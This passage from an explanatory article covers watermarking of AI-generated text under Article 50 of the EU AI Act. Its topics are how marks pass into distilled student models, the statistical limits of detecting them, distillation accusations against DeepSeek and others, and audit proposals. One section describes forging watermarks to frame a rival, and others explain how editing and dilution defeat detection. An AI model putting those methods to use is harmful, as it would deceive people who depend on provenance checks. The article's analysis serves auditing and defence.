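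It is unclear how many other companies have started watermarking their text. The European Commission lists the organisations that have signed its code of practice on marking AI content. In mid-November, 103 had signed the part for AI providers, including Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. The list didn't include Amazon, DeepSeek or xAI. A signature is only a commitment, so it doesn't show that a company's text already carries a mark.

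### The EU rules

Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their watermarks in response to Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it came from AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The rule also binds companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

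The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, is more specific than the Act, which doesn't prescribe watermarks. Independent experts drafted the Code, and it is voluntary. For most content, it asks for both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. *EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, notes that the watermark requirement applies to text of more than 200 tokens even where detection is less reliable. Companies that sign the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while others have to show that their own methods are adequate.

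Two of the exemptions matter for distillation. One covers source code, and the other covers output that passes only between machines, with automatic processing and no exposure to humans. As worded, the second might cover a synthetic dataset that goes straight from one model into another's training. The dataset would still carry Anthropic's watermark if a supported model generated it, because the company applies the watermark to all text from those models.

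The Code also requires providers to offer free detection, but for plain text they may restrict access to verified experts, such as authorities, researchers and journalists. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups like these and for some businesses that must check their own Claude output. OpenAI is also starting with access for researchers, according to *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, points out that for now, anyone checking a text for any provider's mark has to try each detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a shared detection service (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026).

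### How students could inherit marks by accident

People publish chatbot answers on websites, in forums and in public datasets, and developers collect that text for training. Some of it was written by a person and then translated or proofread by a chatbot. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chose every word, while a text that Claude lightly proofread carries little or none.

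A developer can't easily keep a competitor's watermarked text out of its training data. It doesn't have the keys needed to detect the watermark, and Anthropic doesn't currently offer its detector for this purpose.

Editing weakens the marks before they reach a student model. With a four-token window, each score depends on five tokens, so if editors replace a quarter of the tokens at random, only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the scores survive. According to OpenAI's figures for textGrain, the detector catches only 17% of passages after changes to a quarter of the words.

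A student could also inherit several marks at once. If Gemini's key favours "large" after a certain window and Claude's key favours "big", the student would learn something close to the average. Each trace would be weaker, as when one provider splits its text between two keys. Mixing keys should also make harm from a single badly chosen key less likely.

### Accusations of distillation

AI companies accused rivals of copying their models before most of these watermarks existed. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek, but gave no details. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API and believed those people might be linked to DeepSeek.

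In the peer-review exchanges for their paper on the R1 model, which *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that its base model had trained on web text, which contains material written by AI.

Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in a February 2026 post on distillation attacks. It claimed DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and other technical clues, with some corroboration from industry partners.

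None of this evidence was a watermark, and Anthropic had not yet announced one for Claude. Account records can show who collected text, but not that anyone trained a model on it. A radioactivity test could provide evidence of the training, but nobody seems to have published one on a commercial model.

### Whether a test would find a deployed mark

The answer depends partly on settings that the companies keep private. Nemecek and colleagues list several, including the watermark's strength, the entropy below which it switches off and how the companies manage the keys.

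Anthropic discloses only that its watermark uses the key and "a few words that come before". If the window is four tokens, as in Google's published experiments, a tester who can only chat with the student model will probably find no trace of the watermark. Pan and colleagues found none with a three-token window, even in a million tokens of their student models' output.

Changing keys would weaken the evidence further. If a provider uses 12 keys for equal amounts of text, each key's *z*-score is about a twelfth of what a single key would give. The provider can add the 12 scores and divide by √12, but the combined score is only 1/√12, or 29%, of the single-key score. Reaching the same confidence would take 12 times as many tokens.

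Detection also depends on the type of text. Competitors often want a model's code and reasoning, but Anthropic says code generally carries less of the mark than other text. When Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on code from two open models, detection was close to chance. Written-out mathematical reasoning is more promising for a tester, since the student models in the TextSeal work inherited detectable marks from it.

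The largest obstacle is dilution. If 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would contain 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of a pretraining corpus of 15 trillion. A calculation for the green list shows how faint the trace would be, even under generous assumptions:

1. Every position offers a choice between two equally likely words, and the student learns its training distribution perfectly.
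2. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, fully marked data would raise the green share from 25% to about 39.3%, an excess of 14.3 percentage points.
3. If only 0.1% of the data is marked, the excess is 0.0143 points.
4. Reaching *z* = 4 would then take about 150 million tokens of the student's writing.

Real text offers less choice, so the test would need more of it. A chance bias of 0.2 points in the key would be 14 times larger than the trace.

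Detection is much more promising when a developer uses the copied text for fine-tuning, where it can make up most of the data. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published the weights of many of their models, which gives a tester open access, and a provider that stored its answers to the suspicious accounts could run a supervised test. Under these conditions, Sander and colleagues detected SynthID-Text with a three-token window in a student trained on about 2,400 solutions. However, their student was small, and they tested it immediately after training it only on marked text. A commercial model would probably go through further training, and its vocabulary may differ from the teacher's, which would leave fewer positions to score.

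For models trained before August 2026, a negative test for Claude's watermark would mean nothing, because there was no announced mark to inherit.

### A trace as evidence in a dispute

If Anthropic tested a rival's model and found its own watermark, the rival could answer, as DeepSeek did, that its model had learned from AI-written text on the web. The key wouldn't show whether this was true. According to Anthropic, neither the watermark nor its key carries information about individual users, so text from a fraudulent account would leave the same trace as text that a paying customer had posted online.

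The size of the trace could be more useful than the *p*-value. Under the generous assumptions above, an excess of one percentage point in the student's ordinary writing requires at least 7% of the relevant training text to be marked. Stray web pages would be unlikely to account for that much, though a public dataset made with Claude might. This argument needs a careful estimate of the excess and a comparison with clean models.

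A third party could also have imitated the mark. In 2024, Nikola Jovanović and colleagues showed that an attacker could learn to forge some watermarks with less than $50 of queries to the marked model. Someone who wanted to frame a developer could publish forged text where the developer was likely to collect it. This would be expensive on a scale that affects pretraining, but a small fine-tuning dataset is an easier target. The attack may not work on the watermarks that companies now use, whose settings are secret.

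Only the provider can run the full test. It chooses the key, the passages and the scoring method, and the accused can't check the result. If a provider tried 1,000 independent combinations on a clean model, the lowest *p*-value would typically be around 0.001 by chance. Publishing the key would let everyone repeat the test but would also make the watermark easy to remove or forge.

Access to an ordinary detector would help outsiders only a little. Suppose a detector flags 1% of clean 200-token passages, and the inherited mark raises the average score of a student's passages by a tenth of a standard deviation. The detector would then flag about 1.3% of the student's passages. A tester who could see the scores would need around 1,600 passages to reach *z* = 4, but one who saw only yes-or-no answers would need about 18,000. Either tester would also have to know how often the detector flags text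 from clean models, and Nemecek and colleagues note that no provider has published its detector's calibration.

A provider could make its claim easier to check by fixing the test in advance. Before the disputed training, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the key, which would later prove that it hadn't chosen the key to fit the result. An independent examiner could then receive the key in confidence and run an agreed test on the suspect model and several clean ones. Nemecek and colleagues propose accredited audits for claims about deployed watermarks, and the same kind of auditor could run this test. The examiner would still need the account records to determine how the marked text reached the developer.
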